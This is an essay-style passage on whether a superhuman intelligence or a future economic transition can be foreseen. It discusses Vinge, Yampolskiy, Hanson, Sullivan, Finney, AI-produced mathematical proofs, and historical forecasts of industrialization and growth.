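A forecaster who knows what goal a more capable mind will reach still can't predict the side effects. Someone who was certain that Deep Blue would beat Kasparov still couldn't say whether Kasparov would keep his knights. People living through a transition might care most about side effects, such as what happens to their town, and a superintelligence could reach its goal with almost any combination of them.

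Vinge himself once predicted what superhumans would achieve without any idea of how they would do it. In his 1998 replies, he recalled having suggested that after the singularity, people might see any goal achieved if a human could state it and objectively measure success. He conceded to Nielsen, whose examples included sending signals faster than light, that some clear goals would stay out of reach. Vinge's suggestion is bold and may be false, but it is a forecast about what happens after the transition.

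### Yampolskiy's proof

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues that a superintelligence would be unpredictable even if its goals were known. *Unpredictability of AI* (2020) defines unpredictability as people's inability to predict precisely and consistently which specific actions an intelligent system will take to achieve its objectives. His proof is by contradiction. Suppose a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. She could then make the same decisions, so she would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so she can't predict its decisions.

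This is the Deep Blue argument in general form, and it has the same limits. It rules out a perfect forecasting record but doesn't establish how often a forecaster must be wrong. A patient with acute appendicitis can predict that a good surgeon will probably operate, even though she couldn't make most of the surgeon's other decisions. Yampolskiy acknowledged that unpredictability doesn't rule out statistical forecasts that do better than chance. His proof is also about actions, so a forecaster could still be 99% sure of their result.

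It matters more to anyone who wants a guarantee. An engineer who must be certain that a system will never take a particular disastrous action needs to foresee every case in which it might, and a high average score doesn't ensure that she can. A high average score may be enough for someone deciding where to build a port.

Chess also makes the forecaster's task easier because she can list every legal move. Outside a game, a more capable mind may do something that isn't on her list, such as use a technology she hasn't foreseen. Yudkowsky gives the example of sending the complete design of an air conditioner to a craftsman of a thousand years ago. The craftsman might manage to build it, but he would be astonished when cold air came out, because he doesn't know how the pressure of a gas relates to its temperature. If he had known that the senders wanted a cool room, however, he could have predicted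 that result.

### Goldfish, chimpanzees and flatworms

Vinge relied more on comparisons to animals than to chess. In the 1995 interview, reprinted as Wired's *Singular Visionary* (2010), he called the rise of the human race within the animal kingdom the closest analogy to what was coming. His 2005 slides listed it with the printing press, agriculture, fire and the beginnings of life, and he still thought it was perhaps the closest analogy. In a post from the 1998 debate, collected by Finney and colleagues, he guessed that the change would very likely be as large as the difference between a chimpanzee and a human, or even a goldfish and a human.

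Vinge later used a more extreme animal comparison. *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007) supposed that technology would produce creatures who surpass humans "in every intellectual and creative dimension". He wrote that events after that would be as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm, which almost by definition made long-term thinking impractical. In a 2008 interview with Orban, in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, he said that a goldfish could not understand what the two of them were doing that afternoon, and that he believed more strongly than most people that nobody could see beyond the event. So he seems to have dropped his 1998 concession that the future would be only "less understandable", or at least he didn't talk as if he still held it.

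The comparison with chimpanzees has force. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, and the two species had a common ancestor perhaps six or seven million years ago. That isn't a great change in evolutionary terms, yet humans have landed on the Moon, which a chimpanzee couldn't have foreseen and couldn't understand even if it watched the launch. Nobody has shown that a similar step beyond humans is impossible. Eugene Leitl, writing on the same mailing list in July 1998, thought it presumptuous to assume that no similar increase could surpass the human level. He doubted that he could understand a superintelligence to any meaningful extent, because he would then be its peer.

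If there are thoughts that no human brain can hold, people might never notice that they are missing them, just as a goldfish doesn't know that it is missing anything. So people can't easily reassure themselves that no such thoughts exist just because everything seems intelligible.

As evidence, however, the comparison is only one case, and Vinge didn't always accept what it implied. When Wired asked where he would go with a return ticket to the past or the future, he chose fifty years ahead, because he would either find that the singularity had happened or learn in detail why it couldn't. Either way he expected good information, which might be profitable if he came back. If he were like a flatworm at the opera, he would understand too little to bring any information back. In his 2007 talk, he also predicted that space settlement would probably be important after a singularity too, though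 "embedded in inconceivabilities".

### Language and general computation

Hanson's main objection in 1998 was that the comparison puts all creatures on a single ladder, where each can make nothing of the ones a few rungs above it. Intelligence has many dimensions. Clark's nutcracker, a North American bird, hides seeds in thousands of places and finds most of them months later, which hardly any human could do. (Vinge's wording of 2007 avoids this objection, since it supposes creatures who are better in every dimension.)

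Hanson thought that whether one mind can understand another depends on whether it can think abstractly at all. Theories of language, logic and computation distinguish sharply between general systems, which can express a vast range of claims, and restricted ones, which can't. He counted humans as general and goldfish as restricted. A goldfish fails to understand people because it seems to have no abstract thought, so its failure is little evidence about creatures that do. He pointed out that some quite stupid computer systems can understand almost anything if a person explains it in enough detail. The best understanding of new minds might need concepts that don't exist yet, but he saw little reason to think those concepts would be impossible to explain to us. He gave the example of quantum computers, which people had learned a great deal about in a few years of serious study.

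Hanson (1998) argued in *Incomprehensible Minds*, a July mailing-list post, that the burden of proof falls on people who expect incomprehensible minds. The sciences of mind already offer concepts for describing many possible minds and their strengths and weaknesses. People who expect an incomprehensible mind have to claim that the world will start producing minds these concepts can't describe before it has produced many of the ones they can, and that the minds we can't describe will be the important ones. Hanson admitted that he had been "seduced by the apparent generality" of human language and computation, but he thought that enough people with enough time could understand almost anything important.

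Damien Sullivan, whose message Hanson was answering, based a similar view on the theory of computation. In 1936 Alan Turing described a simple machine that could carry out any step-by-step calculation, given enough time and memory. A person with a pencil and plenty of paper can do the same. Sullivan found it somewhat incoherent to use this theory to argue that machines can think and then assume that the resulting mind would do something no such machine can. In his comment on Vinge, he compared a superhuman mind and a human one to a Pentium processor and the much older 8086. He thought talk of goldfish would be justified only by a difference like that between any computer and a wristwatch.

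Sullivan also imagined a being that finds our most advanced theorems obvious because they are wired into its brain, much as a feeling for small numbers may be wired into ours. This head start would let it explore several further layers of truth more quickly, but a broad-minded human with enough time might still follow it. Sullivan accepted that some ideas might have too many parts for a human memory to hold, and added that he might never know if he was wrong.

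His caveat about time and memory matters more than he suggested. If a machine performs 10¹⁵ simple operations in a second, a person doing one operation a second without sleeping would need about 32 million years to repeat them. Turing's result shows only that she could do it in principle. Carrying out the steps also isn't the same as understanding them. John Searle's 1980 thought experiment describes a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book, without knowing the language. A clerk could likewise run a chess program by hand without knowing why its move was good.

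Universality therefore counters the claim that people could never understand a superhuman mind. It is a weaker reply to Vinge, who worried mostly about creatures that think and act faster than people can follow.

Vinge and Hanson disagreed less than the talk of goldfish suggests. Vinge took Hanson to be saying that a creature with human-level cognition could understand higher levels "at least in some general way (though perhaps slowly)". He admitted that he had only his intuition against this, and warned that several of the points behind it depended on assumptions about what superhumans would be like, in particular on comparisons with distributed systems, in which many computers share a task. He also told Sullivan that he didn't expect superhumans to do things like work out first causes or compute with infinite numbers.

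He also suggested that people might fail to recognise a superhuman creation as an intelligence at all, and take it for just another force of nature. They might still be able to predict its behaviour without understanding it, as sailors could predict the tides from the Moon long before Newton explained them.

### What insects know about people

In a debate that he and colleagues recorded, Hal Finney accepted that humans might be like insects beside a superhuman mind, but questioned what would follow. He noted that insects probably understand nothing, so it means little to say that they don't understand people. The comparison needs something that insects do instead of understanding, and Finney proposed that their instincts contain a model of the world, with flowers to find and predators to avoid. The question is then whether this model predicts humans as well as it predicts everything else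 the insect deals with.

Finney thought that insects did reasonably well at predicting humans. Butterflies flee from large animals, which is sensible because some humans try to catch them. Lice, fleas, ants and cockroaches have flourished alongside people, often harming them. These insects foresee the parts of human behaviour that matter to them, though little else. Finney inferred that humans might likewise draw some simple, correct conclusions about minds whose inner lives were far beyond their understanding.

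The argument refutes "completely unknowable", but it is weaker for a rapid transition, because natural selection fitted these instincts to humans over a very long time and we see only the species that survived. Animals that met people suddenly did much worse. Dodos had lived on Mauritius without large predators and showed little fear of the Dutch sailors who landed in 1598. Hunting and the rats, pigs and monkeys that came with the ships drove them extinct within about a century. The dodo's model of the world had been good until the arrival of the ships, a structural break, made it wrong.

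Insects have the same difficulty when people do something new. A moth that steers by distant lights does well until someone hangs a lamp nearby. No instinct prepared mosquitoes for DDT when public-health campaigns began spraying it in the 1940s, but within years resistant mosquitoes had spread in many countries. The insects Finney described therefore show that a simple creature can come to predict a far more complex one after enough exposure, which is different from predicting it before that exposure.

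He could have stressed more that people, unlike mosquitoes or dodos, can reason about an encounter that hasn't happened. A mosquito population adapts only through the deaths of its members. People who had never seen a European ship could still think, however crudely, that newcomers with better weapons might take their land. Whether such reasoning goes far enough depends on how well humans forecast, and we can't learn that from animals.

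### Understanding afterwards

Hanson and Sullivan argued that people could understand a superhuman mind if it explained itself. Even if they are right, people might still be unable to foresee anything it does. In 1903 the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2⁶⁷ − 1, a 21-digit number, equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287. Cole reportedly said that finding this had taken him three years of Sundays, but anyone who can multiply can check it in an afternoon. His audience understood the answer once they saw it, though none of them could have produced it that morning.

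The two positions are compatible, and David Deutsch holds both. He argues that humans are "universal explainers" who can understand anything that can be explained, using computers to make up for their limited speed and memory, so he firmly rejects the goldfish comparison. But he also holds that nobody can foresee the growth of knowledge. On his view, people in 2100 will be able to understand whatever happens in 2099, but we can't predict it now.

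An explanation helps a forecaster only if she receives it before the event and it is short enough for her to absorb. A superintelligence might have no reason to explain itself, or its explanation might be misleading. A rapid transition would also remove Hanson's condition of "enough time". His argument is therefore a strong one against permanent incomprehension, but it has little bearing on foresight.

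People can also foresee an outcome without understanding the play that leads to it. Computers have produced tables of the best play in every chess position with seven or fewer pieces. In one of these positions, perfect play by both sides leads to checkmate only after 549 moves. Even grandmasters can see no plan in long stretches of such games, and most of the moves seem to have no reason beyond the calculation itself. But anyone who consults the tables, including an amateur, knows who will win and exactly when.

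### Following and checking machine-made results

Chess programs provide some early evidence on whether experts can follow the work of a stronger mind, at least in narrow fields. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, studied AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. They searched its internal calculations for concepts that didn't appear in human games, and picked out positions that illustrated each one. Four top grandmasters tried to solve some of these positions, studied AlphaZero's choices, and then tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better the second time. The study had only four players and no comparison group, so practice may explain some of the gain. Still, it suggests that humans can learn new concepts from a program far stronger than any of them, from examples alone.

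Even after the four had learned a few of AlphaZero's concepts, none of them could have predicted its games, and it would still have beaten them.

In July 2025 experimental systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and wrote their proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. Gregor Dolinar, the contest's president, said that the graders found Google's solutions clear, precise and mostly easy to follow. Of the several kinds of results in mathematics, this is the least demanding case, because the problems were chosen to have short solutions that a gifted teenager could find.

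AlphaEvolve, another Google DeepMind system, gave mathematicians a result that they could check but not fully understand. The kissing problem asks how many balls can touch a central ball of the same size without overlapping. In three dimensions the answer is 12. In eleven dimensions nobody knows the answer, but the best known arrangement had 592 balls until AlphaEvolve found one with 593 in May 2025. The evidence is a list of coordinates, and a computer can compare all 175,528 pairs of balls to confirm that none overlap. But the list doesn't show why 593 balls fit, or whether 594 would.

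Some results are easier to understand. *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* describes how Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems later that year. The system sometimes turned results for a few cases into a formula that held for all cases, which mathematicians can study and try to prove things about.

Formal proofs show most clearly the gap between checking an argument and following it. In January 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro and Harmonic's Aristotle together resolved a question about factorials that the mathematician Paul Erdős had helped to pose. Their proof was in Lean, a language in which a small program can verify every step, so a reader could be confident that the proof was valid before anybody understood it. Nat Sothanaphan then translated it into ordinary mathematics, after which experts could follow it quite easily. The argument rests on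 counting how often one has to carry when doubling a number, and it uses a theorem that Ernst Kummer published in 1852.

A verified proof can still mislead, because the checker confirms only that it proves the statement someone typed in. Someone who understands the subject has to check that the statement is the intended one. Aristotle had proved another Erdős problem in November 2025, but mathematicians soon noticed that the wording it worked from omitted a condition, making the question much easier than the one Erdős seems to have intended.

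These cases are moderate evidence against the goldfish comparison. The systems had learned mathematics largely from human writing, and people chose the problems. Minds that were much further ahead, or that had developed their own concepts, might produce proofs with no short translation. Even if each proof were simple, there could be too many for people to work through. If a system wrote a thousand proofs in a day and a specialist needed a week to write up each one, she would need 19 years to finish.

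Checking is also unusually easy in mathematics. If a superintelligence proposed a new tax system and predicted that it would double wages in ten years, economists would have no equivalent of Lean to check the prediction. They could try to follow the reasoning, trust the machine because its earlier predictions had come true, or wait ten years to see whether wages had doubled.

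## Farming and industry as precedents

Nobody has encountered a superhuman mind, but people have lived through enormous changes in how their societies work. The usual examples are the spread of farming, which began more than 10,000 years ago, and the industrial revolution. These are closer comparisons than goldfish or chimpanzees because the people who failed to foresee the changes had brains like ours.

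The argument from these precedents is that hunter-gatherers could not have foreseen cities, a merchant in 1700 could not have foreseen railways or mass schooling, and we can't foresee what will follow the next transition because it will be at least as large. In *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), Hanson wrote that a Roman merchant would be as astonished by our economy as a caveman would have been by Rome's, and that our grandchildren's economy would amaze us just as much. (He soon admitted on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that this was "a bit too boldly" put, and that his last draft had said only that we might be amazed.) He then forecast the next economy in some detail, so he clearly didn't think the comparison ruled out forecasting.

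The precedents of farming and industry support the argument only if people failed to foresee those changes because of their size, and not because they had no data or never tried.

### What economists expected of industry

A few people did try to forecast population growth. In 1696 Gregory King, an English herald and statistician, estimated that England and Wales had 5.5 million people. He expected the number to double in about 600 years, reaching 11 million around the year 2300. It passed 11 million between the censuses of 1811 and 1821, almost five centuries early. Adam Smith, in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), still reported that nobody expected Britain's population to double in less than 500 years. Great Britain's population nearly doubled between the censuses of 1801 and 1851, from 10.5 million to 20.8 million.

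Smith also expected growth to end. He thought a country could become as rich as its soil, climate and position allowed, after which wages and profits would both be low. He suspected that China had reached such a limit long before and that Holland was getting close.

In his *Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798), Thomas Malthus estimated how food supply would limit population. He took Britain's population to be seven million and assumed that, if unchecked, it would double every 25 years. He also assumed that food production could increase by at most enough to feed another seven million people every 25 years. After a century there would be 112 million people but food for only 35 million, so hunger, disease or fewer births would have to limit the population long before then.

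Great Britain had 37 million people in 1901, close to Malthus's ceiling, but he was wrong about how they would live. Their average real income was more than double what it had been in 1800, and they bought most of their wheat abroad with money earned from industry.

David Ricardo's *Principles of Political Economy* (1817) argued that growth would eventually stop. As population rises, farmers have to plough worse land, so food costs more to produce. Employers must then pay higher wages so that their workers can eat, which reduces profits until nobody has a reason to invest. Ricardo thought that better machinery, better farming and imported grain could delay this outcome but not prevent it, and that Britain was still far from it.

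In *The Classical Economists and the Industrial Revolution* (1987), the historian E. A. Wrigley argued that these writers overlooked the change going on around them and that their theory implied it couldn't happen. In the economies they knew, almost everything came from the land. Fields supplied food, wool, leather and fodder for draught animals, while woods supplied timber and most of the fuel for making iron or bricks. Since the supply of land was fixed, producing more of any one of these eventually took land from the others.

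Coal removed that limit because it comes from a stock that built up over millions of years rather than from each year's plants. Wrigley later calculated that supplying the same heat as the coal England and Wales burned in 1800 would have taken woodland covering more than a third of their area. Matching the coal they burned in 1850 would have taken about one and a half times their area.

This is good evidence for two of the claims in the earlier table. King's extrapolation failed because of a structural break: the process generating population growth changed. The economists barely considered a long, general rise in ordinary people's incomes, so their outcome space was incomplete.

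Adam Smith's failure to foresee the industrial revolution is weak evidence that nobody could have foreseen it. Smith taught at Glasgow while James Watt had a workshop in the university, and the first commercial Watt engines started work in the same month that *The Wealth of Nations* appeared. The English had been burning coal on a large scale for well over a century. Smith lacked the theory that heat from coal could replace muscle, wind and water almost everywhere, but the facts he needed to develop it were available to him.

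People also kept expecting growth to end after the conditions that had made this expectation reasonable were gone. Ruttan, in *Can Economic Growth Be Sustained?*, notes that economists have argued over whether growth can last since at least the early years of the industrial revolution. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* traces the forecast of stagnation from Malthus through its later revivals, and Mokyr (2017) discusses the latest revival in *The Past and the Future of Innovation*. If economists still disagree about where growth is heading after observing it for two centuries, then their disagreement in 1800 wasn't due only to their not yet having seen the transition's results.

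### What anyone can know about farming

No comparable evidence exists for farming. People invented writing some five thousand years after the first farms, so nobody knows what the first farmers expected, or whether they thought about the distant future. Skeletons suggest that early farmers in many places were shorter and sicker than the foragers before them, but can't show whether those farmers had hoped for an easier life and were disappointed.

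Weisdorf (2003), in *From Foraging to Farming*, writes that the shift to farming first took place some 10,000 years ago and that scholars have proposed many rival explanations for it. Wheat and barley took a thousand years or more to turn into forms that depend on people to sow them. In Overcoming Bias' *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson quotes a report on a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan full of artefacts typical of much later sites, which suggests that farming villages had much earlier precursors. It isn't clear how early someone would have had to make a forecast for it to count as made "before farming".

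But farming, unlike industry, began independently in several places, including the Near East, China, Mexico and the Andes, so we can compare the outcomes. When Hernán Cortés reached central Mexico in 1519, he found a society with cities, markets, kings, priests, tribute and written records. Its people's ancestors and his had been separated since before either group farmed. Sandberg suggested exploring whether great transitions to new forms of organisation converge under similar circumstances. In this case they converged to a striking degree. Someone who knew only the history of Mesopotamia could have guessed a good deal about what farming would lead to in Mexico.

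That shows that the changes that followed farming had regularities. Nobody in the first farming villages could have found them, because there was no earlier case, such as Mesopotamia, to study.

### Experience and expectation

The German historian Reinhart Koselleck described how people came to notice that the past no longer guided them. In *Futures Past* (1979) he distinguished the "space of experience", the past as people remember and use it, from the "horizon of expectation", what they hope, fear or plan for. Among European peasants and craftsmen before the eighteenth century, the two nearly coincided, so a farmer's son expected roughly the life his father had led. Their larger hopes were mostly about the next world, which nobody's experience could contradict.

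Koselleck argued that people's expectations of the future diverged from their past experience between about 1750 and 1850. Writers began to speak of "progress", and of "history" as a single process leading to something new, while the old maxim that history is life's teacher lost influence. He saw this widening gap as the defining feature of modern times.

Koselleck cited Alexis de Tocqueville, who wrote in 1840 that the past had ceased to throw its light upon the future. Yet Tocqueville evidently thought he could foresee some things, since five years earlier, in the first volume of the same work, he had predicted that America and Russia would each come to hold the destinies of half the world. Koselleck also thought prediction was still possible. In a later essay on the art of prognosis, he argued that forecasters succeed when they rely on structures that repeat, such as the way civil wars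 tend to go.

His evidence also comes largely from educated Europeans' use of words, so it can't show how well people forecast. It does show that many people living through the change knew their experience had become a poor guide to the future. That was a form of foresight that King lacked. A person who expects the future to differ from the past allows for a wide range of outcomes, even if she can't describe them.

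### Few figures and a faint signal

Defenders of foresight can reply that hardly anybody before 1800 was equipped to forecast. Malthus assumed that Britain had seven million people, and the census three years later counted about 10.5 million. Forecasters also had no regular accounts of national income, no series of growth rates, and no record of past forecasts to learn from.

King is a difficult case for this reply because he had better figures than anyone else of his day, and his forecast from them was still wrong. But he was extrapolating a slow trend that later broke, so his failure leaves open whether another method could have given warning.

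The transition was also slow for the people living through it. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts estimated in 1985 that British income per head grew by about half a percent a year or less until 1830. At half a percent a year, incomes rise by about a third over sixty years, and a bad harvest could hide several years' progress.

By a rough calculation, the rise in growth would have taken centuries to detect. Suppose growth rose from 0.1% to 0.5% a year, while harvests and wars moved output up or down by a typical 4% a year. The average over n years has a standard error of 4/√n percentage points. The rise of 0.4 points reaches twice that error when n is (2 × 4/0.4)², or 400 years. Smith and Malthus could not have seen it in total output within their lifetimes, though they might have noticed it in cotton or iron.

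The economists could not have detected the acceleration because it was slow and had barely begun. In a faster transition, as in the earlier example of a jump in growth, a forecaster would notice a large break almost at once, but she would have far less time to use that knowledge. Someone who believes the unforeseeability claim would therefore be only half right to argue that a faster transition is worse because it leaves less time to learn.

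### People who foresaw parts

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, wrote his *Sketch for a Historical Picture of the Progress of the Human Mind* in 1793 and 1794, while hiding from arrest. He expected smaller plots of land to yield more food, medicine to lengthen lives, slavery to end, and women to gain equal rights. He proposed using the mathematics of life expectancy to fund pensions for the old. He also saw that population could outgrow the food supply, a problem Malthus later made famous, but thought people would choose to have fewer children before food ran out.

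Condorcet foresaw several results of the transition without foreseeing its mechanism. Malthus wrote his essay partly to refute him, but Condorcet was closer to what happened to family size. He was badly wrong about other things, such as predicting that tyrants would soon disappear, and he said little about machines and nothing useful about when changes would happen.

Charles Babbage, the English designer of early calculating machines, could observe industrialisation directly. In *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures* (1832) he worried that coal would run out and looked for other sources of power. He suggested that Icelanders might use their volcanic heat to liquefy gases and ship them abroad, making power the island's staple commodity. Iceland does now export its power, though through aluminium rather than liquefied gases. It uses most of its electricity, which comes from rivers and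 volcanic heat, to smelt the metal for sale abroad. Babbage also predicted that the science of calculation would ultimately govern all the practical uses of science.

Condorcet's and Babbage's books show that people could imagine these outcomes in advance. They don't prove that either man was skilled at forecasting, since we may remember them because they turned out to be right, and among enough forecasters somebody will be. A reader in 1795 had no way to tell that Condorcet was a better guide to birth rates than Malthus would be. Babbage wrote later, when railways were already running, and could be much more specific than Condorcet.

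### How much two cases can prove

Even if people had foreseen nothing, two failures would be a small sample. Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough estimate of what they would imply. If a forecaster starts with no idea how often transitions go unforeseen, and all n past ones did, she should give the next one a chance of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of going unforeseen. With two cases, that is 75%. Nobody knows what the first farmers expected, so industry may be the only usable case, which lowers the chance to 67%. The rule treats "unforeseen" as a yes or no, which Condorcet shows it isn't, but it also assumes that the cases are alike, which helps the argument.

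Historians also pick the cases afterwards. Someone compiling a list of great surprises will leave out the changes that people expected, as well as the transitions that people expected but that never happened, such as the age of electricity "too cheap to meter" that the head of the American nuclear programme looked forward to in 1954.

Economists disagree about which past changes count as transitions. DeLong (2013), in *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"*, places the one great rupture in the long nineteenth century and doubts that so profound a change will happen so quickly again. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, finds breaks in productivity around 1650, 1830 and 1930. By Philippon's count, people now over a hundred years old have lived through a transition, while by DeLong's, the next one may have no equal in the past.

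### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson, by contrast, uses the same history to make forecasts. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised 2000) fits curves to estimates of world output over two million years. It treats history as a series of a few growth modes, long periods in which output doubles at a roughly steady rate, and adds the earlier growth of animal brains for comparison.

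| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Speed relative to the previous mode | Doublings so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BC | not known | about 16 |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150 times | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 250 times | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | about 145 times | more than 9.2 |

The last row looks strange, since the world economy has never doubled in 6.3 years. In this model the old and new modes overlap, and a parameter a sets how they combine:

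output = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a),

where x is what the old mode would produce and y what the new one would. If a is large, the new mode replaces the old one sharply. If a is close to zero, each needs the other, and the change takes a long time. Hanson's best fit was 2.4 for farming, which competed with hunting for the same land. For industry it was 0.094, so the shift to industry's full speed was still only half complete in 2020.

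Hanson forecast the next mode by assuming that growth would speed up by about as much as it had in earlier transitions. Dividing 6.3 years by each of the three past ratios gives a doubling time of 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks. To estimate when the next mode would begin, he assumed that industry would last for about as many doublings as an earlier mode. Different versions of that assumption gave 1976 and 1996, which had already passed, and several dates between 2067 and 2120. He conceded that the results were fantastic, but pointed out that similar predictions before the earlier transitions would have seemed just as fantastic.

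The agreement among the three doubling times is less impressive than it looks. Hanson also fitted a simpler model that adds four modes together, with an average error of 1.8% instead of 1.7%. That model gave possible doubling times of 18 days, five weeks, one year and four years. The data could barely distinguish the two models, yet their forecasts differ by a factor of up to about 160. His other estimates moved as well:

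- In April 1998, Hanson, in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, used a model of investment that put the switch to fast growth about a century and a half away.
- In June 1998, Hanson, in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, expected a switch within about 50 years, to a doubling time between one month and four years.
- In 2004, Hanson, in *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, put each mode at 150 to 300 times the speed of the one before.
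- In 2008, he told readers of IEEE Spectrum to expect a speed-up of 60 to 250 times, and a doubling time of a week to a month.

Part of the spread comes from industry's doubling time, which Hanson took as about 15 years in 2008 and 6.3 years in the paper. In the abstract of the final version, from December 2000, he wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode that doubles in days, not years.

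Hanson tested the models on the past using only data up to 1900. The simpler one predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and output actually grew 37-fold. The model he preferred predicted 22-fold, mainly because it put the transition 40 years too late. The result is respectable for a century that included two world wars. But industry was well under way by 1900, so the test shows only that a forecaster can extend a transition that has begun. A curve fitted to data from before 1700 could not have included the industrial mode, which didn't exist yet.

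Later growth provides another test of the model. Under the preferred formula, when the two modes are equal, the growth rate is the average of their rates. That gives about 5.5% a year in 2020, and more in later years. World output has grown by roughly 3% to 4% in an ordinary year since 2000, so the model has overestimated growth so far, even without its prediction of a new mode.

### The ancient data

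All of this depends on figures for periods when nobody was counting. Hanson had 54 data points for two million years, and his hunting era rests on three population estimates: about 10,000 people at its start, half a million some 750,000 years ago, and a figure for its end. With so few points, steady growth looks the same as long stagnation broken by a few bursts. Most of the figures for the farming era come from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who joked that they didn't often pull their numbers out of the sky.

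Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI and its governance, reviewed this evidence in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). He found very little support for a rival to Hanson's model, the view that growth sped up continuously in proportion to the size of the economy. Growth clearly rose in the centuries around the industrial revolution, but a one-off change fits the evidence at least as well as a long-running trend of acceleration. He called most of the premodern data "extremely unreliable".

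In the forum debate that followed, *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Garfinkel called Hanson's three exponentials the neatest alternative. He thought a messier story more likely, in which growth in each era fluctuated below a rough ceiling. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, replied that growth must have sped up during the farming era. If population grew fivefold between the year 0 and 1700, the same rate over the previous 10,000 years would have multiplied it about 13,000-fold, far more than anyone thinks it grew. Garfinkel answered that the data were too poor to tell a trend from noise.

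Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist who had relied on the idea of accelerating growth, wrote in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* that the data were a reasonable but ambiguous fit with it. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) leaves open whether adopting farming raised population growth at all. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) challenges the view that modern growth has held to a steady percentage, finding that productivity instead rises by a similar amount each year. If productivity rises from 100 to 102 in one year, it will later rise from 200 to about 202, so the percentage gain halves.

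The economist David Roodman built a model of accelerating growth with random shocks. When he fitted it only to data up to 1700, it gave roughly a 10% chance that output in 1820 would be as high as it actually was. A forecaster using the model in 1700 would have been only moderately surprised by industry. Roodman designed it knowing that industry had happened, and King had neither the data nor the mathematics. Still, the result suggests that a person could have allowed for a break in the trend without being able to imagine inventions such as the locomotive.

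Garfinkel's doubts therefore weaken both Hanson's forecast and the argument for unforeseeability. If the ancient figures are guesses, Hanson can't derive a doubling time of weeks from them. The argument for unforeseeability assumes that the next transition will be as large as the earlier ones, and guesses can't support that assumption either.

### A surge, or the slow spread of electricity

Some writers reject farming and industry as precedents and prefer the slow spread of ordinary technology. In his 1998 comment on Vinge, Max More expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He argued that even a superintelligence that appeared suddenly would need money, equipment and the cooperation of people and companies, and would mostly have to work at their pace. Businesses had used computers for decades before they reorganised enough to become noticeably more productive.

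Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made a fuller case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguished four steps: inventing methods, developing products, people first using those products, and reorganising work around them. Each step has its own speed limit, and they expected the later ones to take decades. By August 2024, about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

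Their main precedent was the electric motor, whose history the economist Paul David described in 1990. Edison opened his first power station in New York in 1882. In 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they took about another twenty years to reach half. At first, owners replaced a steam engine with one large motor and changed nothing else. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and laid out the building to suit the work, which often meant waiting for the old factory to wear out.

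If the next transition spreads as slowly as electricity did, forecasters will have decades to watch it and correct their forecasts. But they may still not foresee the changes it leads to. A factory owner in 1890 could have predicted that electric motors would get cheaper, and perhaps how quickly they would spread, without picturing the single-storey factory with an assembly line that motors made practical.

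In July 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects a much faster transition, published a reply called *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It argued that people, including professionals such as doctors, were already using chatbots without waiting for their institutions to approve. More fundamentally, it argued that a sufficiently capable AI system, unlike a motor, could do much of the work of reorganisation itself. Narayanan and Kapoor think that laws, liability and the need to test things in the real world would still hold such a system back. In November 2025 members of the two camps published a joint article agreeing that AI would look like a normal technology until much stronger systems existed, and that those systems would not be normal if people deployed them soon. They still disagreed about how soon that might be.

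Christiano's comments in the forum debate suggest another reply to More. If an automated part of the economy doubles every year or two, then once it makes up 10% of the total, it adds about five percentage points to the annual growth of the whole, and about ten a year or two later, even if every other business carries on as before. Frictions would keep the surge gentle only if they slowed the automated part itself.

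Hanson's model can include such friction, since a low value of the parameter a means that the new mode depends heavily on the old one. In a case Hanson worked out with industry's low value and a doubling time of 2.3 weeks, the economy would grow by a larger factor within six years of the first noticeable change than it had in the previous two million years. This happens because the friction in his formula shrinks along with the doubling time. The frictions More describes don't shrink this way, because a court case or a clinical trial takes about as long however fast the machines run. Which of them is right depends on how much of the economy has to wait for people. Farming and industry can't be used to estimate that, because people did the work in both.

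### What the precedents support

King's mistake is still the best warning that a forecaster who extends present growth through a transition may be wrong by centuries. The best theory of her day may also rule out what happens, because it treats as fixed something that isn't. It would help her to ask which of her own assumptions resembles Ricardo's about land. The supply of skilled human labour is an obvious candidate, and Hanson's 2008 forecast starts from that.

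Past forecasters' failure to foresee industrialization does not by itself show that we cannot foresee a future transition. King wrote in 1696, long before industrialization, and Babbage in 1832, when it was under way, so their cases should not be treated as the same failure. King also had no earlier industrial revolution to learn from and no reason to include a large break among the possibilities he considered. Forecasters today have that precedent and can assign a meaningful probability to such a break. However, they cannot use the precedents to estimate its speed to within a factor of a hundred, and once it starts they may have much less time than Babbage had to improve their forecasts.

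## How well forecasts have done

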